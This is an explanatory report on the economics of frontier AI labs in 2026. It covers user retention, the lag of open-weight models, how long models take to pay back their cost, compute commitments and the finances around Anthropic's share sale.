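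A lab learns soon after a launch how well the new model has done. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model climbs fast and levels off within weeks. To see where the users come from, Demirer and colleagues compared daily use of the main models in the 20 days before and after each launch. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new use rather than take it from existing models. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, since other events in the same weeks could have affected use, but the Claude pattern suggests that many users switch to a newer model from the same lab.

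*State of AI* grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and tracked how many stayed. Retention was highest among those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, with about 40% of each group still active in the fifth month. Retention was much lower in later groups, and some models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, never had a loyal group. According to the study, users build the first model that can do a valuable job into their systems, and then have little reason to switch to a later model that is only as good. If so, a release that is two months late could lose these users for much longer than two months. But even in the best groups, about 60% of users had left by the fifth month. Some of those who had left Claude 4 Sonnet by October were probably still Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

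Most users rely mainly on one model. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the share of firms using a single model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% two years later. Most of the other firms still used one model for more than 90% of their usage, perhaps because they were only trying out the rest. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that 36% of applications in OpenRouter data running to April 2026 used more than one model, and that the typical application sent all its tokens to one.

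Whole companies look less committed to a single supplier. In Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on transactions by more than 70,000 American businesses, 52% of those that paid OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. The findings are compatible because a company can run its customer service on one model while its programmers use another. A company that already pays both suppliers can also move work between them without signing a new contract.

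Price seems to matter less than quality, though the evidence is narrow. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, so quality could not explain the differences in sales. A 10% lower price was associated with about 12% more tokens sold, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. Part of that response arose because OpenRouter's software can automatically pick a cheap host. The estimate covers only the short run, and it does not measure how many Claude users would switch to a cheaper GPT, because labs rarely change the prices of closed models.

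OpenRouter's data probably overstates how fast the wider market moves. Its customers are disproportionately young software companies, and the platform is designed to make switching easy. A bank that has spent months on security checks will change supplier more slowly. Azure has more customers of that kind, but in the period studied it offered few closed models besides OpenAI's, so its records are of little use for measuring switching between labs. Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription.

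### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. The lag sets a rough limit on how long a lab can sell an ability before anyone else can host a model that matches it. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day up to 28 May by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

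The word "significantly" shortens the measured lag, because scores with overlapping margins of error count as equal. The lag appears somewhat longer in the raw scores. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5, then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The lag also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence.

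One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many problems, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This gives it worked solutions without having to discover how to produce them. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250,000, compared with the $7 billion that the invented lab spends on development. The follower still has to train a capable model of its own to learn from those answers.

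Distillation cannot begin until the follower has access to the stronger model, so it shortens a lead without removing it. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a four-month lag in scores may mean a longer lag in real work. Labs also distil their own models into cheaper versions, which lowers the price of last year's abilities even when no rival is involved. It is hard to tell from outside how much each follower relies on distillation, because better training methods also help small models catch up with large ones. In August 2026, for instance, Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, had matched GPT-5.6 Luna on a widely used index.

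Not all customers switch when an open-weight model matches a closed model's benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones of equal measured capability, yet accounted for only a quarter of the tokens used on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something customers value, or customers distrust the cheaper models for reasons such as privacy and support.

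That reluctance may be fading. A Simple Model, a finance website, cites a report by The Information that open-weight models had about 65% of the tokens on a model-comparison service in June 2026, up from 34% in January. But token share is a poor guide to revenue. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, 65% of tokens is only about 16% of spending. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts a similar split, with users who gain little from a better model taking the cheap one and users who gain a lot staying with the premium one. The frontier labs would then lose much of their volume but little of their revenue, at least until open-weight models became good enough for the most valuable work.

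### Customers who stay while models change

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most striking evidence that a supplier can outlast its models. Its net revenue retention was about 900% on 30 September 2026, as Rijo reports. Companies usually define the measure like this:

net revenue retention = revenue now from the customers of a year ago ÷ revenue a year ago from those same customers

Over one year, total spending by Anthropic's existing customers grew ninefold, counting those who left as spending nothing and excluding those who joined during the year. Anthropic replaced its leading model at least three times in that period. If most customers had switched labs to follow the best model, their spending on Anthropic could hardly have grown that much.

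The figure does not show how many customers stayed. Suppose 100 customers spent $1 million each last year. This year 40 leave, and the other 60 spend $15 million each. Revenue from the group rises from $100 million to $900 million, so net retention is 900% even though 40% of the customers left. Gross retention, a stricter measure that excludes any increase in a customer's spending, would be 60%.

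Fast growth also inflates the 900% figure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold over the year, while businesses were moving from small trials to daily use. A company that ran a trial in September 2025 and gave Claude to all its programmers in 2026 may have multiplied its spending by 50 without comparing suppliers. If customers' total spending on AI had grown ninefold, 900% would mean that Anthropic had only kept its share of that spending. If total spending had grown 15-fold, Anthropic would have lost two-fifths of its share.

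Ramp's figures suggest that customers are easy to win and may be just as easy to lose. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026 and passed OpenAI's for the first time. Ramp describes the market as having low lock-in and minimal switching costs. Anthropic was releasing a new Opus model about every ten weeks early that year, so its customers seldom had to leave to get a recent model. Its retention figure therefore gives little idea of how many would stay if Anthropic held a release back for six months.

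## How long a model takes to pay back its cost

A model's payback time is how long a lab must sell it before the total gross profit equals the development cost. Calculating it requires the development cost, the monthly gross profit at launch, and how fast that profit grows.

### The payback formula

Call the development cost K, the monthly gross profit at launch P, and its monthly growth rate g. After t months the model is earning P × e^(g × t) a month, where e is about 2.718. Adding up everything it has earned since launch gives

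total gross profit = P × (e^(g × t) − 1) ÷ g

The model has paid for itself when this total equals K. Solving for t gives

payback time = ln(1 + g × K ÷ P) ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If gross profit stays flat, the payback time is simply K ÷ P.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that research for GPT-5 cost $5 billion and that the model earned $2 billion in gross profit over four months, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, it would take 10 months to pay back the research cost, or about 8 months if gross profit grew by 5% a month, but the model's tenure was about four months.

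The $0.5 billion is an average over the four months, so the figure at launch was lower. If gross profit grew 10% a month, roughly as fast as OpenAI's sales, it started at about $0.4 billion, and the payback time is still about 8 months. For simplicity, the table uses $0.5 billion as the starting figure and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the GPT-5 inputs | Payback time in months |
|---|---|
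| None | 10.0 |
| Gross profit grows 5% a month | 8.1 |
| Gross profit grows 10% a month | 6.9 |
| Gross margin of 25% | 13.3 |
| Gross margin of 45% | 7.4 |
| Gross margin of 50% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 bears $2 billion of research | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 bears $10 billion of research | 20.0 |

If gross profit isn't growing, halving the development cost shortens the payback time as much as doubling gross profit does. Growth matters less because it has little time to compound in a few months. For growth alone to cut the payback time to four months, gross profit would have had to rise fivefold in that time. In practice, the development cost matters most because it is the least certain. Across Sevilla and colleagues' range for the margin, the payback time falls from 13 months at 25% to 7 months at 45%. It varies from 4 to 20 months across reasonable choices about which research to charge to GPT-5.

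A model can also keep earning after its successor arrives. If GPT-5's gross profit had stayed at $0.5 billion a month for four months and then fallen by 10% a month, the model would have paid for itself about 13 months after launch. If it had fallen by 20% a month instead, gross profit after the first four months would have totaled no more than $2.5 billion, and OpenAI would never have recovered the last $0.5 billion of the model's cost.

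These late sales seem to be small. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). Rapid growth exaggerates the effect, since a model that sold well a year ago did so in a much smaller market. But a lab that needs a year to recover a model's costs is relying on months when its models have so far earned little.

The same calculation gives a much better result for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Its gross margin was above 80% before deducting training costs and partners' share of revenue, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026). At 80%, the quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue leaves gross profit of $4.5 billion a month. Serving customers would have taken $3.4 billion of the $9.9 billion compute bill, leaving $6.5 billion for research.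 Adding the entire $1.7 billion staff bill brings development costs to $8.2 billion for the quarter, or $10.9 billion for four months, the period used for GPT-5.

Anthropic's gross profit would cover that cost in 2.4 months, or 2.8 months if partners kept 10% of revenue. Early in 2026 the company was replacing its leading model about every ten weeks, or 2.3 months, so on these figures its models came close to breaking even before they were replaced. They may have done better, because Anthropic's compute bill was smaller when it developed the models it sold that summer. But the estimate leaves out the cost of data and any other research costs that the filing does not list separately.

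The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of a delay. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for another month of testing and still replaced it on the same date, it would have lost about $0.5 billion, a quarter of the model's gross profit. This estimate assumes that customers would not have bought an older OpenAI model instead. Many probably would have, so the true loss would have been smaller.

### When each model costs more than the last

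Suppose a model pays for itself in 6 months, and its successor costs four times as much and earns three times the gross profit. The successor takes 6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8 months. If the pattern continues, the next two models take 10.7 and 14.2 months. With flat gross profit while each model is on sale, the general rule is

new payback time = old payback time × growth in cost ÷ growth in gross profit

A lab can offset rising development costs for a while by improving its gross margin. Raising the margin from 40% to 80% doubles gross profit on the same sales. If costs grow fourfold each generation and revenue grows threefold, that would make up the difference for two generations but not three. A margin cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run revenue has to grow as fast as development costs.

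Amodei gave a new version of his per-model argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, this time including the cost of inference. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. That gross profit of $3 billion repays the training cost in four months and leaves $2 billion. Meanwhile the lab spends $10 billion on the next model, which would need to earn $30 billion of gross profit a year to pay back as quickly.

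At $3 billion a year, the current model would need 40 months to cover its $10 billion successor. So a lab that always has one model on sale and one in development covers its research only if

cost of the next model ÷ monthly gross profit of the current one < tenure of the current one

### When the whole company makes a profit

A company's accounts express the same condition as shares of revenue. A lab makes an operating profit only when

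research ÷ revenue < gross margin − other costs ÷ revenue

The invented lab has a gross margin of 40% and other costs equal to 20% of revenue, so it can afford to spend up to 20% of its revenue on research, but it spends 70%. OpenAI's gross margin minus its other costs was minus 13% of revenue in 2025, so it would have lost money even if it had spent nothing on research.

The condition limits research spending as a share of revenue, so a lab whose revenue triples every year can triple its research spending every year and stay profitable. It risks a loss if revenue growth slows after it has committed to the next year's research.

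### Profit and the demand forecast

Labs have to order compute a year or two before they use it. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei argued that a lab's profit in a given year therefore depends mainly on how well it predicted demand when it placed the order. The lab chooses the total amount of compute, and customer demand then determines how much is left for training.

His example is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It plans to use half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for training. If demand matches the forecast, the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The other rows below apply his numbers to different levels of demand.

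| Compute serving customers ($ billion) | Compute left for training ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| 33 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 210 | 110 |

If demand is lower than expected, the lab loses money but has plenty of compute for research. If demand is higher, it makes a large profit but has little compute left for its next model, so profit is partly a sign that the lab bought too little compute. The lab breaks even when training's share of compute equals its gross margin, here 67%. Amodei expects labs to settle at a smaller training share.

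His example includes no costs other than compute. If other costs took 20% of revenue, the profit in the planned case would fall from $50 billion to $20 billion, and the lab would make a loss if training took more than 58% of compute.

Buying too much compute is more dangerous than buying too little. Amodei described a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion that expects it to grow tenfold each year. The lab would order $1 trillion a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027, when it expects $1 trillion of revenue. If revenue were only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the lab from bankruptcy. He therefore accepted that Anthropic may miss some sales. His host replied that a lab would gain a great deal from the extra compute if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

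Dwarkesh Patel also asked why training should stay at around half. He argued that if better models are so valuable, a lab should spend more on them and make no profit. Amodei answered that returns diminish. Raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion, a factor of 1.4, produces only a slightly better model, and the lab might gain more by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. That is a good reason for one lab to stop short of 100%. The argument is weaker if a slightly better model is enough to take a rival's customers, because a small improvement in quality then brings a large gain.

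### What the labs projected and what happened

Dwarkesh Patel said in the interview that Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028. Amodei called such dates uncertain and added, "We could be profitable in 2026 if the revenue grows fast enough." Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but it had an operating loss overall for the first nine months of that year, and the plan presumably referred to whole years.

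In May 2026, Anthropic projected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million and compute costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Quartz (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company projected revenue of $10.9 billion and warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable as payments for compute came due. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that Anthropic would make a profit in the third quarter (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). In September, Anthropic itself told investors to expect a second profitable quarter, The Irish Times reported.

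| Anthropic in 2026 | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Second-quarter compute per dollar of revenue | 56 cents | 48 cents |
| Second-quarter operating profit | $559 million | $974 million |
| Third-quarter profit, July forecast | over $1 billion | operating loss of $567 million |
| Third-quarter profit, company's forecast | profit | operating loss of $567 million |

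Anthropic's second-quarter profit beat the forecast by more than the table shows. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, says the forecast of $559 million excluded share-based pay, while the actual profit of $974 million counts it as a cost. On the adjusted measure, which excludes both share-based pay and donations, Anthropic made about $2.2 billion. The newsletter also says Anthropic paid SpaceX a reduced rate for compute in May and June, so part of the profit may have been temporary.

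Both third-quarter forecasts were wrong about the operating result but would be right if judged by adjusted profit, which was about $2.6 billion. The May warning was more useful to investors than either forecast.

OpenAI's spending has been much further from its forecasts. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, dates the earlier forecast of $25 billion to February. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it expects to use about $41 billion in the rest of the year. *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) says an earlier projection had annual cash use reaching $45 billion only in 2028.

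OpenAI now expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026, about 16% more than it had previously forecast. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the company also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If its 2027 forecasts for revenue and cash burn both hold, cash burn will fall from 129% of revenue in 2026 to 38% in 2027.

A July presentation obtained by the Financial Times sets out OpenAI's longer-term plan. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report, gives OpenAI's expected revenue as $350 billion in 2030 and about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030 combined. Over those five years, OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than its total revenue, and to use up $278 billion of cash. In May it had put the five-year shortfall at $305 billion. If the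 $278 billion total still holds after the overrun in 2026, OpenAI will need another $193 billion of cash between 2028 and 2030. The reported figures do not separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers, so they cannot show when OpenAI expects a typical model to pay for itself.

Anthropic's results in 2026 partly support Amodei's account of profit. He said in May that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and saw 80-fold growth in the first quarter, presumably an annualized figure. A profit followed, consistent with his argument. But Anthropic made a loss the next quarter, even though sales kept growing, because it bought extra compute at high short-term prices. In his example, the amount of compute is fixed once the lab has ordered it. A lab that buys more at the last minute may lose some or all of the profit from unexpected demand.

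OpenAI fits the argument less well. Its revenue beat a forecast, but its cash burn still rose by $20 billion. Much of the cash went to compute contracts and hardware development, according to 杨, and OpenAI also cut prices to win business customers. These were largely choices about how hard to compete, and a better demand forecast would not have changed them.

### How much revenue the spending requires

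Anthropic has $70 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If that were its whole compute bill and other costs stayed at 45% of revenue, it would need $127 billion of revenue to break even over the year, or about $105 billion without another donation charge like the third quarter's. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic could break even with revenue growth of 18% to 27% a quarter, well below the third quarter's 47%. Any extra compute it buys will increase the revenue it needs.

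Anthropic could recover the cost of its models and still disappoint its shareholders, because its share price depends on larger profits. In August, Fortune (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a value of $2 trillion, if investors valued it like the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology-heavy companies. By early December its market value was $1.4 trillion, according to Dina, which would require $41 billion to $56 billion on the same basis. If Anthropic kept 20% of its revenue as profit after tax, it would need $206 billion to $280 billion of revenue, three to four times the third-quarter rate.

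Amodei estimated that the industry as a whole would be building about 100 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year in total. In the slowest growth he considers plausible, the industry's revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and trillions by 2030. If capacity grew as he estimated but revenue grew that slowly, compute would cost several times as much as customers were paying in 2028. These are rough figures that he worked out in his head, but they show how expensive it could be if revenue arrived a year or two late.

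### The best case for profit and the best case against it

Optimists think the losses are temporary because the market for AI is enormous. Sevilla and colleagues argue that if models can do most paid work, revenue could dwarf development costs even if margins are thin and each model is soon replaced. They cite Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, in 2023. (OpenAI expects to use up more cash than that in 2026 alone.) Amodei adds that the high cost of entry should leave only three or four suppliers, as in cloud computing, and that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. Competition would then reduce profits without eliminating them.

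This case depends on development costs levelling off before revenue does. Amodei expects this because compute is tripling every year and the economy cannot keep up, so labs will eventually run out of money to spend on larger models. But the size of the economy limits revenue too. A lab gains from the slowdown only if customers keep paying for frontier models once the models grow more slowly. Anthropic's results are the best support for this view so far, because its revenue grew more than twice as fast as its compute costs over the year to the third quarter.

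Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei in the interview that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. So a lab must keep making progress indefinitely, in a field where rivals pick up new methods unusually fast. Amodei conceded that if AI models learned to produce new models by themselves, that ability could spread throughout the economy and leave nobody with a lasting advantage.

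The pessimists are right only if competitors keep catching up within months, customers switch when they do, and the cost of staying ahead grows faster than sales. Suppose a model just earns back its development cost before competitors catch up. If each successor costs four times as much as the model before it, earns three times the gross profit and stays ahead equally long, the second model recovers 75% of its cost and the third 56%. The third costs 16 times as much as the first but earns only nine times the gross profit, so the lab loses seven times the first model's development cost on it.

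## What compute contracts and investors demand of the labs

A lab orders computing capacity long before it knows how well its next models will sell. Anthropic generally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). In that time it may replace its leading model several times. These contracts to buy or lease capacity in future years are called compute commitments. Many are "take-or-pay", so the lab pays even for capacity it does not use.

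### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain because it belongs to arrangements that carry a right to terminate or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding money, buildings or permits (filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

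That makes 24% of the total look flexible, but only $4.3 billion of the flexible part falls in the first 12 months, or 6% of that year's payments. If sales fall short of expectations in 2027, Anthropic will have little room to reduce its payments.

Eight days later, another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion and the 12-month figure to $70.7 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported. Anthropic expects about half of the total, $451.6 billion, to fall before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

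The table lists some of the largest contracts. The Google and Amazon figures come from the 2 November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Microsoft and Broadcom figures come from the final prospectus. The SpaceX figure comes from an earlier confidential draft that Reuters saw, as described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (KSL, 2026).

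| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | to June 2033 | as above, or for some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom (2026 lease) | about $125.2 billion | five years | only after a default |
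| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | to 2029 | 90 days' notice, after an initial period |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have promised capacity in return, and Sean points out that the labs pay only as the companies deliver it. If a data centre opens a year late, the labs' payments for it are therefore delayed along with the computing.

### Payments and expenses

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million comes to $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due in 12 months. By the end of October, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, by the company's own measure. At that rate, revenue would cover the payments and leave about $11 billion for staff and all other expenses.

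A payment and the related expense can fall in different years, so those numbers don't by themselves show a loss. Anthropic records an expense as it uses the capacity and a payment when the money leaves its bank account, so the payment comes first if it pays a supplier in advance or buys a chip outright. Third-quarter compute expense was equivalent to $39.5 billion a year, and the payments due are 77% higher than that. Part of the gap is growth in capacity, and part may be timing.

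Anthropic's deal with the chip company Broadcom has the opposite effect, because Anthropic records the expense before it pays the cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way, it would record the expense when it used the chips but pay no cash at that time. If the note stayed unpaid for five years at 9%, Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion.

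The notes free up cash while the company is growing, but if the expected growth doesn't happen, the company will owe more than the original rent.

### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

Anthropic's income is far less certain. Kahn reports that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That equals about 15% of the compute payments due in the 12 months from September, and about 1% of its total commitments. Most of its other customers can cut their use at short notice. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," to generate the cash that the commitments require.

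The company has tried to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts pass some of the risk to customers but lower the company's margin. A business that expects better or cheaper models within months has reason to refuse or demand a large discount.

Amodei has said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. If the forecasts are sound, revenue would fall short of the plan about one time in ten. He also said buying too little compute would send customers to competitors. Since then, the company has had to buy short-term compute at high prices to meet demand, which fits his account of cautious planning. Even so, its total commitments are more than ten times its annual revenue.

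### OpenAI's contracts and its plans

OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The largest are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. The Microsoft contract resulted from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

The tally counts contracts at face value and includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. It may also omit some contracts, since its total for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is about a quarter below the figure in the prospectus. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it must spend the full $730 billion or could cancel a large part of it.

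OpenAI's planned compute spending is separate from the commitments it has signed. In February 2026, it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, which it presented as scaling back its plans. The July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, 43% higher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the later figure may include infrastructure that the earlier one left out. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of how much cash it would use. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so spending can rise without OpenAI providing all the money itself.

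Oracle, one of those partners, sold shares and bonds in November and then said it had all the funding it needed to deliver the OpenAI contract, including financing from its own suppliers (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). It also dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026). Even with funding in place for the buildings and chips, Oracle's investors still depend on OpenAI paying the rent for years afterwards.

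### Operating leverage

When a company's costs stay the same whatever it sells, small changes in revenue cause large changes in profit. This is called operating leverage. Suppose a lab has $70 billion of fixed costs and plans for $100 billion of revenue, which would give it a profit of $30 billion. If it sells 20% less, its profit falls by two-thirds, to $10 billion. When all costs are fixed, the rule is

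percentage change in profit = percentage change in revenue × (planned revenue ÷ planned profit)

Here planned revenue is 3.3 times planned profit, so each 1% shortfall in revenue reduces profit by 3.3%. The table compares this lab with one that pays only for the compute it uses, so its costs are always 70% of revenue.

| Sales compared with plan | Revenue ($ billion) | Profit with fixed costs ($ billion) | Profit with costs at 70% of revenue ($ billion) |
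|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 120 | 50 | 36 |
| As planned | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% lower | 80 | 10 | 24 |
| 40% lower | 60 | −10 | 18 |

Fixed costs also make a delay more expensive. If the lab holds back a model for three months of extra testing and loses 10% of its sales to rivals during that time, its revenue falls by $2.5 billion. A lab that pays for compute by use would save $1.75 billion on compute, so its profit would fall by only $0.75 billion. With fixed contracts, the lab saves nothing on compute and its profit falls by the full $2.5 billion, more than three times as much. The lab accepts this larger potential loss when it signs the contracts, before deciding whether the model needs more testing.

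The same arithmetic applies to enforcing rules on customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had violated its usage policy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than Anthropic's operating loss for the period. If Anthropic had banned all of these customers and their share of the compute had sat idle, its operating loss would have grown by nearly the full amount of that revenue.

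All of this assumes the lab has spare capacity. If customers are already waiting for compute, a lab that bans one customer can sell the capacity to another, and delaying a new model costs it less because the old one still sells out. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the summer of 2026, when it was paying extra for short-term capacity. The pressure to release early is therefore probably strongest when a lab has overestimated demand and needs a new model to use its idle capacity.

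A lab with disappointing sales could also be forced into cuts. Anthropic would probably save money fastest by giving up its SpaceX capacity, which Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop first. At full delivery, the two SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic could exit one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. After that, it would have to look for savings in costs it can change without a supplier's consent, such as hiring, marketing and outside testing.

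A slump in sales might hurt training less than one would expect, because the lab must pay for its compute anyway and using it costs little extra. If customers leave that compute idle and nobody will sublet it, the lab may as well train a new model on it. The lab could be short of money but still have plenty of computing power and a strong reason to use it to win customers back.

### Suppliers that own shares

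The companies that sell compute to Anthropic have also become some of its largest shareholders. Alongside its share sale in November, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock to seven suppliers at the public price. Google and the chip designer Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $0.5 billion. Google now owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

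Some of this money returns to the suppliers that invested it, because Anthropic uses the cash from selling them shares to pay for their chips or data centres. But $26.0 billion would cover only four or five months of the payments due over the next year, so customers and other investors have to supply the rest.

Google's and Amazon's earlier funding deals put more direct pressure on Anthropic. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones measured in units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public versions, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they are to reach. But under such terms, a lab that grows slowly could lose funding as well as sales.

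Amazon's stake in Anthropic shows how much a supplier can gain from a lab's growth. Amazon lent the lab $6.2 billion through notes that convert into about 1.84 billion shares. At the sale price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the loan.

Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini, but its stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the same price. If Gemini took enough business to reduce Anthropic's value by 10%, Google would lose about $15 billion on its shares, in addition to any lost compute sales. That gives Google some reason to compete less fiercely. Google also has reason, as both a supplier and an owner, to want Anthropic to use more compute. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

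SpaceX has a simpler conflict of interest. Taking back the capacity it rents to Anthropic would hurt a competitor and free up chips for its own model, Grok, but it would also be expensive. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned $5.0 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic. Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term compute that quarter, although neither company has confirmed the connection. If Bloomberg is right, either company could badly damage the other at three months' notice, but would also do itself serious harm.

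### The market in autumn 2026

In early September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion or more on its first day of trading at about 60%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Interest rates then rose, and investors sold the shares and bonds of companies that run AI data centres, such as CoreWeave. KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026), a Reuters report, says the data-centre companies Switch, Nscale and SB Energy were among those that delayed their listings. By late October, Anthropic was the only large technology company still planning to list that autumn.

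Investors also began to worry about larger companies. In late October, KSL reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 2% on concern about the cost of AI, and that an indicator of Meta's credit risk had reached a record high after the company increased its planned spending on AI. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some investors were considering valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion.

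Even so, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. The main offering raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced a total of $93.5 billion including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The sale to suppliers brought the company's proceeds to $117.6 billion before fees. That would cover 20 months of compute payments at the rate now due, even with no revenue from customers.

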